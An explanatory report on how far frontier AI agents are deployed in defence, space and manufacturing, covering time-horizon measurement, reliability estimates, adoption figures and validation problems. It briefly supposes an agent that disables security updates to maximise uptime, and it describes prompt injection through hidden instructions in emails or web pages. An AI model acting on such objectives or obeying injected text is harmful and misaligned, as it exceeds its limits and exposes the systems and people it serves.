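# Deploying frontier AI agents in space, defence and advanced manufacturing, and whether deployment limits scientific progress

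## What is being deployed, and where adoption is slow

Frontier AI agents are systems, built on the most capable general AI models, that plan, use tools and carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. As of the end of 2026, they can finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. Space agencies, armed forces and manufacturers have automated parts of their work for decades, but they have been slow to deploy frontier agents on the spacecraft, weapons and production lines they depend on.

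Some organisations may not use agents because they are unprepared, even though the agents are good enough. In that case, better models will change little until the organisations catch up. Alternatively, the agents may still fail too often at this particular work, which would be enough to explain the slow adoption. The explanation may also differ between tasks within the same organisation. Slow adoption may hold science back, because much research needs spacecraft, instruments and materials that somebody has to build and run.

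Deployment here means using an AI system in an organisation's regular work, rather than in a demonstration or pilot. Most published evidence on deployment comes from the United States and may not apply to countries that buy and license technology differently.

### What a frontier agent can do at the end of 2026

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international group of experts, describes an agent as a general model combined with software, called scaffolding, that gives it tools such as memory, a web browser or control of a computer. A user states a goal in ordinary language. The model then takes a step, reads the result and chooses the next step, repeating this until it finishes the task or stops without finishing.

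The usual yardstick for such systems is the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced in March 2025. It expresses the difficulty of a task as the time a human expert needs for it. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the evaluators first pay skilled professionals to do each task and record how long they take. They then run the agent six times on every task and fit a curve that predicts its chance of success from the human time. In simplified form the curve is

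P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon: when t equals h, the chance of success is one half. The agent's own working time does not enter the formula, and on tasks it completes it is usually several times faster than a person.

In January 2026, METR (2026) put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at about 4 hours 49 minutes and noted that horizons had grown roughly sixfold in the nine months since the measure appeared. In May, it added a warning to its chart that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that capabilities are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable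 Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of press coverage, reports that the update adds tasks that take people far longer and that horizons on METR's original chart double every four months. METR's January post puts the long-run doubling time at six to seven months.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizon of any single model. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, a systematic error as large as the spread between human testers would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way, putting that of Claude Opus 4.5 anywhere between about 2 and 11 hours. The difficulty added by a tenfold increase in human time also varies. In *On the estimation and validity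 of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes and tasks taking them 30 are almost equally hard for AI, so the early rise in horizons from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than the next tenfold rise.

The larger difficulty for a factory or a space agency is the kind of task METR uses. These are mostly self-contained problems in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear criteria for success. When METR applied the same method to operating a computer by sight, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter. METR put the horizon of Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a 2025 model, at about two minutes for making coffee in a real kitchen. The people METR times also know little about the project beforehand, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could do in two hours. An engineer who has worked on a satellite for fifteen years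 would be much quicker at tasks involving it, and would know things about it that nobody wrote down.

Models do worse in trials on ordinary work than the benchmark suggests. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models, including the two in the title, real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard the group sets for its employees. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam (2026) compared time horizons estimated from benchmark scores with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are shaky, because Naam inferred the benchmark horizons from a general capability index instead of using METR's measurements, and some of the workplace tasks may have been impossible for anyone. Still, both comparisons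 suggest that the benchmark overstates how well models do at real work. Newsroom America also reports that METR's staff scored a set of AI-designed evaluations and judged none of them useful.

Agents are very strong, and improving fast, at long software tasks whose results a machine can check. They are weaker when success depends on judgment or the work involves seeing and handling things. Space, defence and manufacturing have plenty of both kinds of work.

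### The automation these sectors already have

An aircraft autopilot holds a heading and an altitude. An industrial robot repeats a weld inside a fenced cell. On Mars, NASA's Perseverance rover uses a program called AutoNav to choose routes around hazards, because radio signals take minutes to arrive and nobody on Earth can steer it in real time. By 11 October 2026 the rover had driven more than 45 kilometres, a record for any vehicle on another world, according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026). (JPL is the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which runs the mission for NASA.)

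The rover's On Board Planner also schedules some of its work, deciding on the spot when to carry out activities, which cuts wasted time and energy (Chien, Francis and Gaines, *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*, 2026). The software reached the rover in late 2023, more than two years after the landing, and has raised the mission's scientific productivity by more than 10%, according to Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026). Deployment has had a modest but direct effect on science here, because the planner lets the same rover do more research with the same instruments.

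None of these systems is a frontier agent, although common descriptions of "AI agents" would include them. *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025), from the US Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found no universally agreed definition. It described agents as systems that sense, process and act, a description that even a simple autopilot meets. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Signals Directorate with its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, gives a narrower description, in which agents built on language models can pursue objectives that the user has left underspecified and make long-term plans to do so.

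This difference makes frontier agents harder to test. AutoNav may misjudge a rock, but it cannot rewrite flight software or send an email. Its designers know its inputs, its possible outputs and roughly which mistakes to look for. A frontier agent with access to a computer can do most things a person could do at that computer, which makes it useful but also means that testers cannot list every mistake it might make. GAO noted in 2025 that many existing evaluation methods do not suit agents because they leave out how an agent interacts with other systems.

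Official counts of "AI" often combine frontier agents with other kinds of AI. The defence uses examined in GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026) included both automatic target recognition and agentic AI. Such a count could rise even if frontier agents were hardly used.

### What space, defence and manufacturing have in common

People in these sectors call a function mission-critical when its failure can result in the loss of lives, a mission or a very expensive asset. Steering a spacecraft into orbit is mission-critical, unlike booking hotel rooms for the flight controllers. An online shop can withdraw a faulty update within minutes, but an operator that sends a bad command to a satellite may permanently lose contact with it.

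The equipment also stays in service for a long time. The US Air Force still flies B-52 bombers that Boeing delivered in the early 1960s, and factories commonly keep machine tools for decades. AI models are replaced within months. METR added at least seven new ones to its chart between February and May 2026. If an organisation spends a year testing one model, the developer may be selling another by the time it finishes, and the test results may not hold for the new model.

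Much of the data an agent would need is secret or proprietary. Developers need permission to train a model on classified sensor recordings or a supplier's process settings, and the owners often cannot send this data to an outside data centre. Realistic trials are also scarce. Engineers cannot test a landing on Mars before the mission itself, military exercises only approximate combat, and a plant manager who lends a production line to an experiment loses that day's output.

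A lack of expertise also slows adoption. AI developers employ the people who understand these models best, so a ministry or a parts manufacturer has to build up its own staff or hire help. GAO's 2026 audit found that the office leading AI adoption in the US Department of Defense faces workforce challenges in putting its own policy on responsible AI into practice. *It's Time for AI Policy to Get Serious*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that industrial firms often need heavily customised combinations of software, hardware and organisational change before AI is of meaningful use to them.

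The consequences of a mistake differ by sector. After launch, engineers can send most spacecraft new software but no new parts, so an error that damages the hardware is usually permanent. Armed forces face adversaries who study their systems and try to make them fail. Agents give those adversaries a new way to do this, called prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads and follows. A factory can usually repair what breaks, but it loses money while the production line is stopped. It can also try an agent on one machine while the rest keep running, which neither a space mission with a single spacecraft nor an army in battle can easily do. Trials are therefore probably easiest for manufacturers, though manufacturers may also have the least money to spend on them.

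What an organisation can do about slow adoption depends on its deployment capacity, meaning the people, test facilities, secure computing, contracts and authorisations it has for putting AI into use. Two satellite operators may get access to the same model on the same day. If only one has a good simulator, a secure network cleared for the model and engineers who know how to test it, that operator can start work, while the other may need years to prepare.

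CSIS cites the early car industry as a precedent. European engineers led in design, but the United States built the mass market because it had the assembly line and the roads. An inventor's lead can thus matter little without the means to use it. The comparison cannot measure the size of this effect for AI, and CSIS is advocating a scheme to train young workers to help firms adopt the technology.

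### Three roles for an agent

Whether an organisation "uses agents" is too coarse a question, since the risk depends on what happens to the output.

An agent used as an office assistant searches documents, summarises meetings and drafts reports. A person reads the result, and a mistake usually wastes some time or causes embarrassment. The organisation still has to protect its data, but it can learn by trying the agent out.

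As an engineering tool, an agent writes code, proposes a design or plans an operation, and engineers check the result before anything physical depends on it. In a 2025 test, Perseverance completed the first AI-planned drives on another world (Brown, 2026, *Perseverance has driven a marathon across Mars*). The AI did its planning on Earth, and engineers checked the commands before sending them. An agent that fails half the time can be valuable in this role if checking takes much less effort than doing the work and catches the failures. Much of the advantage disappears when a thorough check takes as long as the original task.

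As an operational component, an agent acts on a running system, for example by adjusting a machine, rerouting a drone or commanding a satellite, and nobody reviews each action first. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an agent tasked with maximising a system's uptime, which might disable security updates because they cause restarts. It would meet its target but leave the system open to attack. An agent that completes only half its tasks correctly is no use in this role. According to METR's January post, some reliability-critical tasks require a success rate of 98% or more.

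Organisations reach operational reliance when a real decision or machine action depends on the AI's output. This can happen without anyone deciding that it should. An engineer who has approved two hundred correct plans may stop reading new ones closely, and a commander may act on a summary that an AI office assistant wrote.

Distinguishing between these roles helps in interpreting official statements. The guidance from the five countries opens by stating that agentic systems increasingly support mission-critical capabilities in defence and critical infrastructure, but on the same page it advises organisations to use them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. These statements are compatible if "support" means paperwork and analysis around a critical function. If it means controlling the function, some organisations have already gone further than their own security agencies recommend.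 The guidance does not give enough detail to tell which meaning applies.

### Four requirements before an organisation relies on an agent

Validation means gathering evidence that the agent does its intended task in the conditions where the organisation will use it. Safety assurance means using argument and evidence to justify confidence that the risk of harm is acceptably low, including harm the agent could cause while doing its task well. Procurement covers the contract to buy the system, and authorisation is the formal permission to run it. For example, a US official grants an authority to operate to accept the security risk of running a system on a government network. Workforce readiness means having people who can direct the agent, notice when it is wrong and take over from it, and who have enough time at work to do so.

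An office assistant on an unclassified network mainly needs the permission and some training, while an operational component needs all four. The work can then stall because the test team needs the agent on a secure network to gather evidence, but the official who controls that network wants to see the evidence before allowing the agent onto it.

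## How far AI is in use in defence, space and manufacturing

Figures on AI adoption mostly count people who have opened a tool or firms that report using one. Neither count measures how far an organisation's work depends on AI. Separating four stages of use makes that easier to judge.

Staff have access when they are allowed to use an AI tool and can open it at their desks. Regular use begins when they use it daily or weekly because it helps with their own tasks. The tool is integrated into a workflow when managers rewrite a procedure so that one step uses the AI, and colleagues responsible for later steps plan around the result. The last stage is operational reliance, when decisions or machines depend on the AI.

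One way to tell the stages apart is to ask what would happen if the tool stopped working for a day. If staff only have access to it, hardly anyone would notice. If they use it regularly, they would get less done. If it is integrated into a workflow, work would pile up at one step until people went back to the old procedure. If operations rely on it, someone would make a decision late or with worse information, or a machine would stop.

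Organisations need not pass through the stages in order. The On Board Planner on the Perseverance rover went straight to operational reliance, yet it would add almost nothing to a count of users. An office can have thousands of daily users for years without changing any procedures. The early stages are also much easier to measure, which is probably why officials quote them so often. Login records show how many people use AI, but finding out whether a decision depended on it means asking the people who made the decision.

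### Defence

In December 2025 the US Department of Defense opened GenAI.mil, an internal website where staff can use commercial AI models. In an email quoted on the website of Joint Base San Antonio, Texas, defence secretary Pete Hegseth announced that it was on the desktops of all military personnel, civilians and contractors. At first the site offered only Google's Gemini. Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT were added on 31 August 2026, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026).

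The number of GenAI.mil users rose quickly. Jacob Glassman, a senior research official, put it at more than 1.2 million in April (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents*, 2026). In June Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that 1.5 million of its 3.5 million people were using AI every day (DefenseScoop, *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*, 2026). By early July the portal had recorded almost 1.7 million users (Kelley, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, 2026). On 22 September another official, James Mazol, said that 1.7 million out of 3 million people had used it and that about half a million were "power users" who seemed to use generative AI nearly every day (Harper, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*, 2026). Two days later, Graham reported that it had had more than 2 million users in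 one week (*GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, 2026).

These figures conflict, and Michael's 1.5 million daily users looks too high. Less than two weeks after his remarks, the department's Chief Digital and AI Office, CDAO (2026), announced that over 1.6 million people had used the portal at some point and had entered tens of millions of prompts in its first six months. If that means fewer than 100 million, the average was at most about half a million prompts a day. Use was surely heavier in June than in January, but if 1.5 million people each sent one prompt a day, the total would pass 100 million in under ten weeks. Michael may have counted everyone who had ever used the portal as a daily user. Mazol's figure of half a million, about a sixth of the workforce, is easier to believe.

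The figure of 2 million users in one week cannot be right if only 1.7 million people had ever used the portal. But Mazol may have been quoting an old total, since the press had reported nearly the same number in early July. The arrival of ChatGPT and Grok could have attracted many new users since then.

The 80,000 users counted before the growth were using earlier tools, not the portal. Michael gave the figure for December, which could suggest that the portal opened with that many users. Mazol dated it to January 2025, the start of the second Trump administration, and connected it with models that the Air Force Research Laboratory and others had built in-house. Michael explained the growth by saying that people already used AI in their private lives but had not known where to find it at work or what the rules allowed. Better models may also explain part of the growth, because staff moved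 from in-house systems to some of the best commercial ones.

The number of users does not measure what people do with the tool, whether they check its answers, or whether their work improves. Michael's examples were writing a job description and drafting a yearly report to Congress, which by this account takes five hours with AI instead of 200. Vincent reports that the version of ChatGPT on the portal supports document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration. These are all office tasks. Glassman described a short-handed team that used the portal for a report to Congress and called the result its best in five years, but doubted that there would be "cold, hard metrics" for all the gains. Michael and Glassman both work in the part of the department that oversees the portal, and neither offered an independent check of the reports. By June, only 50,000 people had signed up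 for training, about one for every thirty users, though there was a waiting list.

The number of agents on the portal is even harder to interpret. Glassman said in April that staff had built 100,000 in two weeks, and by June CDAO was counting hundreds of thousands. People can build agents that fast only if each one takes very little effort. ChatGPT's equivalent, the custom GPT, is a chatbot with saved instructions and files, and Vincent mentions filling out travel forms as one use for the new tools. Many of the department's agents are probably of this kind, and few are likely to carry out long tasks with little supervision. It is also unclear from these figures how many of the agents people still use.

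Integration started later. *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026) describes a team that is streamlining workflows for units such as the 82nd Airborne Division and the XVIII Airborne Corps. In June CDAO moved a search engine for more than 50,000 defence policy documents onto the portal, so its users now look up rules through the portal. In September the department's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it was considering how to change the way it integrates agents and maps the workflows they would join. Stanley also worried about a shortage of computing power, which would matter more for agents than for chat because an agent calls the model many times to finish one task.

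The portal is also unsuitable for most military operations because it is cleared for sensitive but unclassified data, while armed forces plan and direct operations largely on secret networks. Mazol said in September that the department would bring frontier models to its secret and top secret networks, so this was still a plan nine months after the launch.

The department also counts AI use cases, which are specific scenarios in which somebody employs AI. CDAO officials told GAO that the department had reported 378 of them as of February 2026. A portal with a million users could count as one use case, as could a tool that serves one laboratory. The total therefore gives some idea of how widely the department has spread AI across its functions, but not of how much any function depends on it.

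Maven provides the clearest sign of operational reliance on AI in defence. It began in 2017 as a project to recognise objects in images and video. According to GAO, it directs analysts to abnormal or significant activity in near real time. A Pentagon official cited by Harper says more than 100,000 people use the current version, the Maven Smart System. The portal has far more users, but Maven's users work much closer to combat. The US military also reportedly made extensive use of AI tools for warfighting in the war with Iran.

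Michael said that specialists still draw up target lists "independent of AI", and that AI could help choose when to strike a target, given the weather and the position of friendly forces. If commanders follow the AI's suggestion, that is still operational reliance, since who is nearby can depend on when the strike happens. The lists may also depend partly on AI, because an analyst who looks at a building because Maven flagged it has already relied on AI, even if a person makes every later judgment. AI software has controlled an F-16 fighter only in test flights, which do not count as deployment at any stage.

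### Space

Space agencies show the reverse pattern. They have long relied on AI to operate spacecraft from on board, but have had more trouble using it on the ground. Perseverance's navigation and scheduling programs are one example of on-board use. In 2020 the European Space Agency launched Φ-sat-1, an experiment in which a small neural network discarded cloudy pictures in orbit to save transmission time. SpaceX's Starlink satellites manoeuvre to avoid predicted collisions without waiting for a controller's command. None of these systems involves a frontier agent.

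Frontier AI is at an earlier stage in space operations. The drives that AI planned for Perseverance in 2025 were a test. NASA and Google are also testing a medical robot that could help astronauts with health problems and routine tasks on future missions to the Moon and Mars. In *NASA, Google test AI-powered medical robot for deep space missions*, Dille (2026) describes the robot as a proof of concept. The motivation is much the same as for AutoNav, since a crew near Mars could not hold a live conversation with a doctor on Earth.

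In September 2026, NASA's deputy administrator, Matt Anderson, announced a directive on data, software and AI in a memo that described obstacles to the agency's work on the ground (Cowing, 2026, *Treating Data and Software as Strategic Assets and Accelerating AI*). Staff had sent more than 1,400 submissions through an ideas box and other channels, and Anderson writes that all of them stressed the need for better data infrastructure. Teams keep the same information in a dozen places and repeat the same security reviews. A manager assessing suppliers, or an engineer comparing a result with flight data, can wait weeks or months for data that NASA already has. Pilot projects of proven value stall before they reach a mission.

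The directive gives NASA's Chief Data and AI Officer authority over data and AI across the agency and sets up a governance board, chaired by Anderson, to make the decisions. Every centre and mission directorate must appoint a senior official for data and AI. NASA will also build one searchable platform for its important data and software. Until now, offices have restricted access to data by default and negotiated exceptions case by case. The platform will let authenticated staff open data appropriate to their role, and will apply the rules on sensitive information and arms exports when they try to open it.

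If Anderson is right, better models would do little for these projects, because an agent cannot help an engineer with flight data it cannot read. The memo is limited evidence, though, since Anderson was arguing for a reform and does not say how many pilots stalled. Some of the delay may also come from engineers who rightly refused projects that had proved their value in an office but fell short of what a mission requires. The directive removes the wait for data and perhaps some repeated reviews, but it provides no evidence that an agent is reliable enough to command a spacecraft.

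An order from President Trump to rename AI "super intelligence" is changing NASA's communications and digital systems and worrying its employees, according to Dinner (2026), in *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself*.

### Manufacturing

Manufacturing has proper surveys, though most headline figures also include businesses such as shops and law firms. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 19.8% of American firms were using AI in early May 2026. The share was 37% among firms with at least 250 employees and 32% among those with 100 to 249. Manufacturers are below the national average, at about 14% in February 2026.

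That share was under 2% in September 2023, but part of the rise since then comes from a change in the survey question. The Bureau first asked firms whether they used AI to produce goods or services. In November 2025 it began asking whether they used AI in any business function, so a machine shop that uses a chatbot only to draft emails now counts as a user.

In Europe, 20% of businesses used AI in 2025, according to Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026). In manufacturing, the share rose from 6.93% in 2021 to 17.27% in 2025, according to Salikhov's *Implementation of Artificial Intelligence in EU Industry*, which apparently uses Eurostat's series for that sector. These figures are already out of date. Use across all sectors in Germany rose from 26% to 37% in a single year, according to Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), and in Finland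 it rose by 17 percentage points to 55%, according to Tilastokeskus' *Tekoälyteknologioita käytti 55 % yrityksistä vuonna 2026* (2026). The German figures aren't directly comparable with American ones, because the German survey leaves out firms with fewer than ten employees and the American survey includes them. None of these surveys covers China, the world's largest manufacturer.

Large firms are much more likely to use AI than small ones. *Firm Size and Sector Gaps in Enterprise AI Adoption* (2026) reports that 23% of German firms with 10 to 49 staff used AI in 2025, against 57% of firms in a larger size class. In Finland, the share is 83% among firms with at least 100 staff. Colajanni (2026), in *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity*, found that small and medium-sized firms lagged in every European country studied. The share of firms using AI therefore understates the share of work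 done in such firms, because a workshop with five people counts as much as a car maker. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of American firms use AI, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees.

Most of this use is shallow. According to the same paper, 57% of the firms that use AI use it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing, followed by strategy and IT. A survey by the employment research institute IAB (2026) found that 90% of German workplaces that use generative AI rely on tools open to the general public, and only 16% have bought models further trained on their own data. In Finland, 27% of firms have written rules or guidance for AI, about half the share that use it. Integrating a tool into a workflow includes writing down a procedure, so many of the Finnish firms that use AI have probably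 not gone beyond regular use.

Factories also use AI that has little to do with language models. In machine vision, a camera photographs each part, and a model trained on pictures of good and faulty parts identifies defects. In predictive maintenance, sensors record vibration or temperature, and a model estimates when a bearing or pump will fail so that mechanics can replace it beforehand. If the line rejects a part or stops a machine because of a model's output, that is operational reliance. Each model has one narrow task, however, and engineers can measure its errors by comparing its output with inspected parts and actual breakdowns.

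Few firms use AI to control machines or in production. *Künstliche Intelligenz im Mittelstand* (Zimmermann, 2026), a study for the German development bank KfW, found that 14% of small and medium-sized firms use AI to generate language and 10% to recognise text, but only 3% use it for data analytics and 1% to move machines autonomously. These figures cover all sectors, including many firms that have no such machines, but office tasks are the most common use, as in the American figures. Inzonex's *How EU manufacturers use AI*, a company's summary of Eurostat data for 2024, reports that 26% of the EU manufacturers using AI apply it to production, slightly fewer than apply it to marketing and sales. If that proportion still held in 2025, between 4% and 5% of all EU manufacturers were using AI in production.

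AI use also varies widely between industries. The OECD calls adoption in EU manufacturing modest and highly fragmented, with pharmaceuticals and electronics ahead and food, textiles and basic metals behind. In another study, the bank KfW (2026) found that 23% of smaller German manufacturers that do a lot of research and development used AI, second only to knowledge-based services at 28%.

Firms may be neglecting the more valuable uses of AI. Colajanni found that image recognition and process automation had the strongest links with higher labour productivity, though this is a correlation, and productive firms may simply buy such systems sooner. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), which uses data on US factories from 2017 and 2021, found that industrial AI harmed productivity and profits at first and that the gains came later, which gives firms a reason to hesitate. A chatbot subscription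 costs little and is easy to cancel, but a new inspection system requires a firm to change its production line and absorb losses until the system works, which a small supplier may not be able to afford.

### Where each sector is slow

The US Department of Defense as a whole is no longer slow to adopt AI. It has given three million people access to frontier models, and probably few organisations of its size have done so as quickly. It has been slower to rebuild procedures around the models, and slower still to bring them to the secret networks where commanders and their staffs make most operational decisions. NASA has relied on narrower software in flight for years, but has struggled to move AI from successful trials into missions.

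The label fits manufacturing best, since most manufacturers were not yet using AI regularly in the latest American and European figures. That is surprising, because trials are much easier in a factory than in defence or space. Part of the explanation is that many manufacturers are small and have nobody whose job is to run trials.

Whether the later stages are moving too slowly is harder to judge. GenAI.mil had been open for less than ten months when Stanley spoke about mapping workflows, and large organisations commonly take years to reorganise around a new technology. None of them can responsibly move faster than they can gather evidence that an agent does its job.

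## Validation of an agent's work

A benchmark measures how well a model does on a fixed set of tasks, which the benchmark's makers usually choose because a machine can score them. Validation is narrower because it tests one agent on one organisation's task in real working conditions. A high benchmark score is a good reason to try a model, but it cannot replace validation.

Suppose a satellite operator wants an agent to diagnose battery faults. The testers would use the operator's telemetry, including the gaps and mislabelled channels, and give the agent the same tools and permissions it will have in service. Before the test, they would write down what counts as a correct diagnosis and how many missed faults and false alarms the operator can accept. A good result would support using that agent on that satellite's batteries, but it would be weak evidence that the agent can diagnose faults in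 the thrusters.

Agents' results can vary widely between tasks, even inside one company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents speed up the company's own research. Agents finished 46% of the delegated tasks that take people two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (2026) reports that they succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). A manager who knew only the 46% figure would therefore trust the agents too little with the checks and too much with the inference code.

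### Why agents are hard to validate

Ordinary software usually gives the same output for the same input, so a test that passes today will pass tomorrow unless someone changes the code. A language model normally picks each word partly at random from the most likely candidates, so two runs of the same task can diverge early and produce different results. Testers therefore have to repeat each task many times.

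The number of test runs needed grows quickly with the reliability an organisation requires. If runs are independent, an agent must succeed 299 times in a row before testers can be 95% confident that its success rate is above 99%, and 2,995 times for 99.9%. METR runs each benchmark task six times, which is enough to fit a curve across many tasks, but six successes out of six are compatible with a true success rate as low as 61%. Scoring 3,000 runs takes little human time if a computer can do it, but about 500 hours if an engineer needs ten minutes to judge each result.

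That evidence applies to one version of the agent, but a vendor may retrain the model or change the software around it without renaming the product.

Models learn mostly from public material, which contains little about a company's in-house programming languages, part numbers or test procedures. An agent may substitute something plausible from the public equivalent, and a benchmark built from public material won't reveal the problem.

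Many tasks, such as writing a maintenance plan or a hazard analysis, have no automatic check comparable to compiling a program. Models may also be worse at these tasks. Newsroom America reports that reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for success, has driven the gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm. Organisations may therefore have the most trouble validating agents' work on the tasks where agents are most likely to make mistakes.

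### What a 27-hour horizon means at 99% reliability

In METR's November update, Kinniment and colleagues found that public models had 50% time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. An operator that needs 99% reliability wants to know how short a task must be for such a model to achieve it.

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025), a researcher at Oxford, proposed a simple way to estimate this. Suppose an agent has the same chance of a fatal error in every minute of the task, counted in the time a human would need. Its chance of success then decays like a radioactive element whose half-life is the 50% horizon h:

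P(t) = 0.5^(t/h)

Solving for the longest task an agent can do with success rate p gives

t = h × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

The model assumes that a long task consists of many steps and that failing any one of them fails the whole task. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work therefore has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. If the agent's time horizon is 27 hours at 50% reliability, multiplying by ln(0.99)/ln(0.5) (0.0145) gives a horizon of about 23 minutes at 99%. At 99.9% the horizon is 2.3 minutes, and each additional nine divides it by about ten.

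Newer data suggest that 23 minutes is too high. The constant rate predicts an 80% horizon about 32% as long as the 50% horizon. METR measured 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ratio of 25%. For GPT-5, the figures were 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes, a ratio of 18%, as forum user tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*. Both models were less reliable on short tasks than the constant rate predicts.

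Ord gave up the constant rate in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve. This curve adds a second parameter, k:

P(t) = 0.5^((t/h)^k)

When k is 1, the failure rate is constant. When k is below 1, failures come disproportionately early. Hamilton's estimates were below 1 for every model and mostly close to 0.6. METR's own curve, the one with steepness b, fits slightly better than the Weibull, and GPT-5's two horizons imply a b of about 0.81. Applying each curve to a 27-hour horizon gives very different answers:

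| Assumed curve | 80% success | 99% success | 99.9% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 8.7 hours | 23 minutes | 2.3 minutes |
| METR's curve, b = 0.81 | 4.9 hours | 6 minutes | 20 seconds |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 4.1 hours | 1.4 minutes | 2 seconds |

The curves nearly agree where METR has data but diverge where it has little. In Ord's comparison, the last two differed by a factor of 20 at a 99% success rate, and Ord calls horizons at that level "deeply uncertain". METR does not publish them for two reasons. Measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks would distort the result, since even a perfect agent scores only 99% if one task in a hundred is impossible.

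Agents' time horizons may be much shorter still in real work. Naam's ratios imply that agents at OpenAI succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks of about 12 minutes, though the earlier doubts about those comparisons also apply here.

Better models should narrow the gap. METR expects horizons at high reliability to grow about as fast as those at 50%. With a constant failure rate, the 99% horizon would have to double about six times to reach 27 hours, which would take two years at the recent pace of one doubling every four months. On the Weibull curve, it would have to double ten times, which would take almost three and a half years.

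It is also unclear whether agents really become less likely to fail as a task goes on. If half of all tasks are hard and half are easy, and each kind has a constant failure rate, the agent soon fails most of the hard ones. The tasks still running are then mostly easy, so the average failure rate falls even though the rate within each task hasn't changed. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a mixture of tasks with constant failure rates can always produce METR's curve when b is 1 or less. Using METR's repeated runs of the same tasks, Zhao found no evidence that failure rates fall within a task. For some frontier models they may even rise, but that result depends on assumptions that the data cannot confirm.

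For an organisation with one task in mind, the differences between tasks matter more than the shape of the curve. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An agent may therefore be dependable on a task much longer than its 99% horizon, or useless on a much shorter one. The organisation can only find out by testing the agent on its own task repeatedly.

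An automatic check also makes retrying more useful. If an agent succeeds half the time and a program catches every failure, seven independent attempts give a 99% chance of at least one good result, and ten give 99.9%. Retrying doesn't help with tasks the agent always fails.

### Twelve companies' experience with agents

*Agentic AI in Industry* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, May 2026) describes what happens when companies try to use agents on their own products. The three researchers, from Swedish and Dutch universities, interviewed 16 practitioners from 12 companies about AI in software engineering, for more than 45 minutes each on average. Seven of the companies had more than 1,000 employees, two had between 100 and 1,000, and three had fewer than 100. Some worked under safety regulation.

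The researchers placed each company on a six-level scale according to the most advanced practice that it used in production:

| Level | What the company does | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Individual use | Staff use AI tools that the company has not provided | 0 |
| 1. AI assistants | The company provides tools that help with coding, debugging and documentation | 7 |
| 2. Task agents | Agents handle bounded tasks, such as reviewing code or analysing logs | 4 |
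| 3. Collaborative AI | Under human direction, agents divide work among themselves across stages of development | 1 |
| 4. System builders | Agents produce complete software from a description of what it should do | 0 |
| 5. Self-optimising AI | Agents monitor, repair and rewrite software by themselves | 0 |

Four companies, two at level 1 and two at level 2, had experimented with more advanced agents than they used in production. Four barriers recurred across the 12 companies, though not every company faced all of them.

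One difficulty was context management. An agent can take in only so much text at once, and companies spread the information it needs across code, requirements, design documents and regulations that different teams maintain. One level 1 company used agents to find product knowledge but would not let them write code for its embedded devices. A participant there called it an "unfair comparison" to judge agents against developers, because the agents did not have all the information.

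Models also performed poorly on proprietary content, such as in-house languages, hardware tools and protocols. One level 2 company that worked with such languages and hardware still put bounded code-review agents into regular use, and reported that they cut the time to resolve bugs from days or weeks to hours. It kept broader automation out of production, partly because adapting models to its own languages was expensive and only partly successful.

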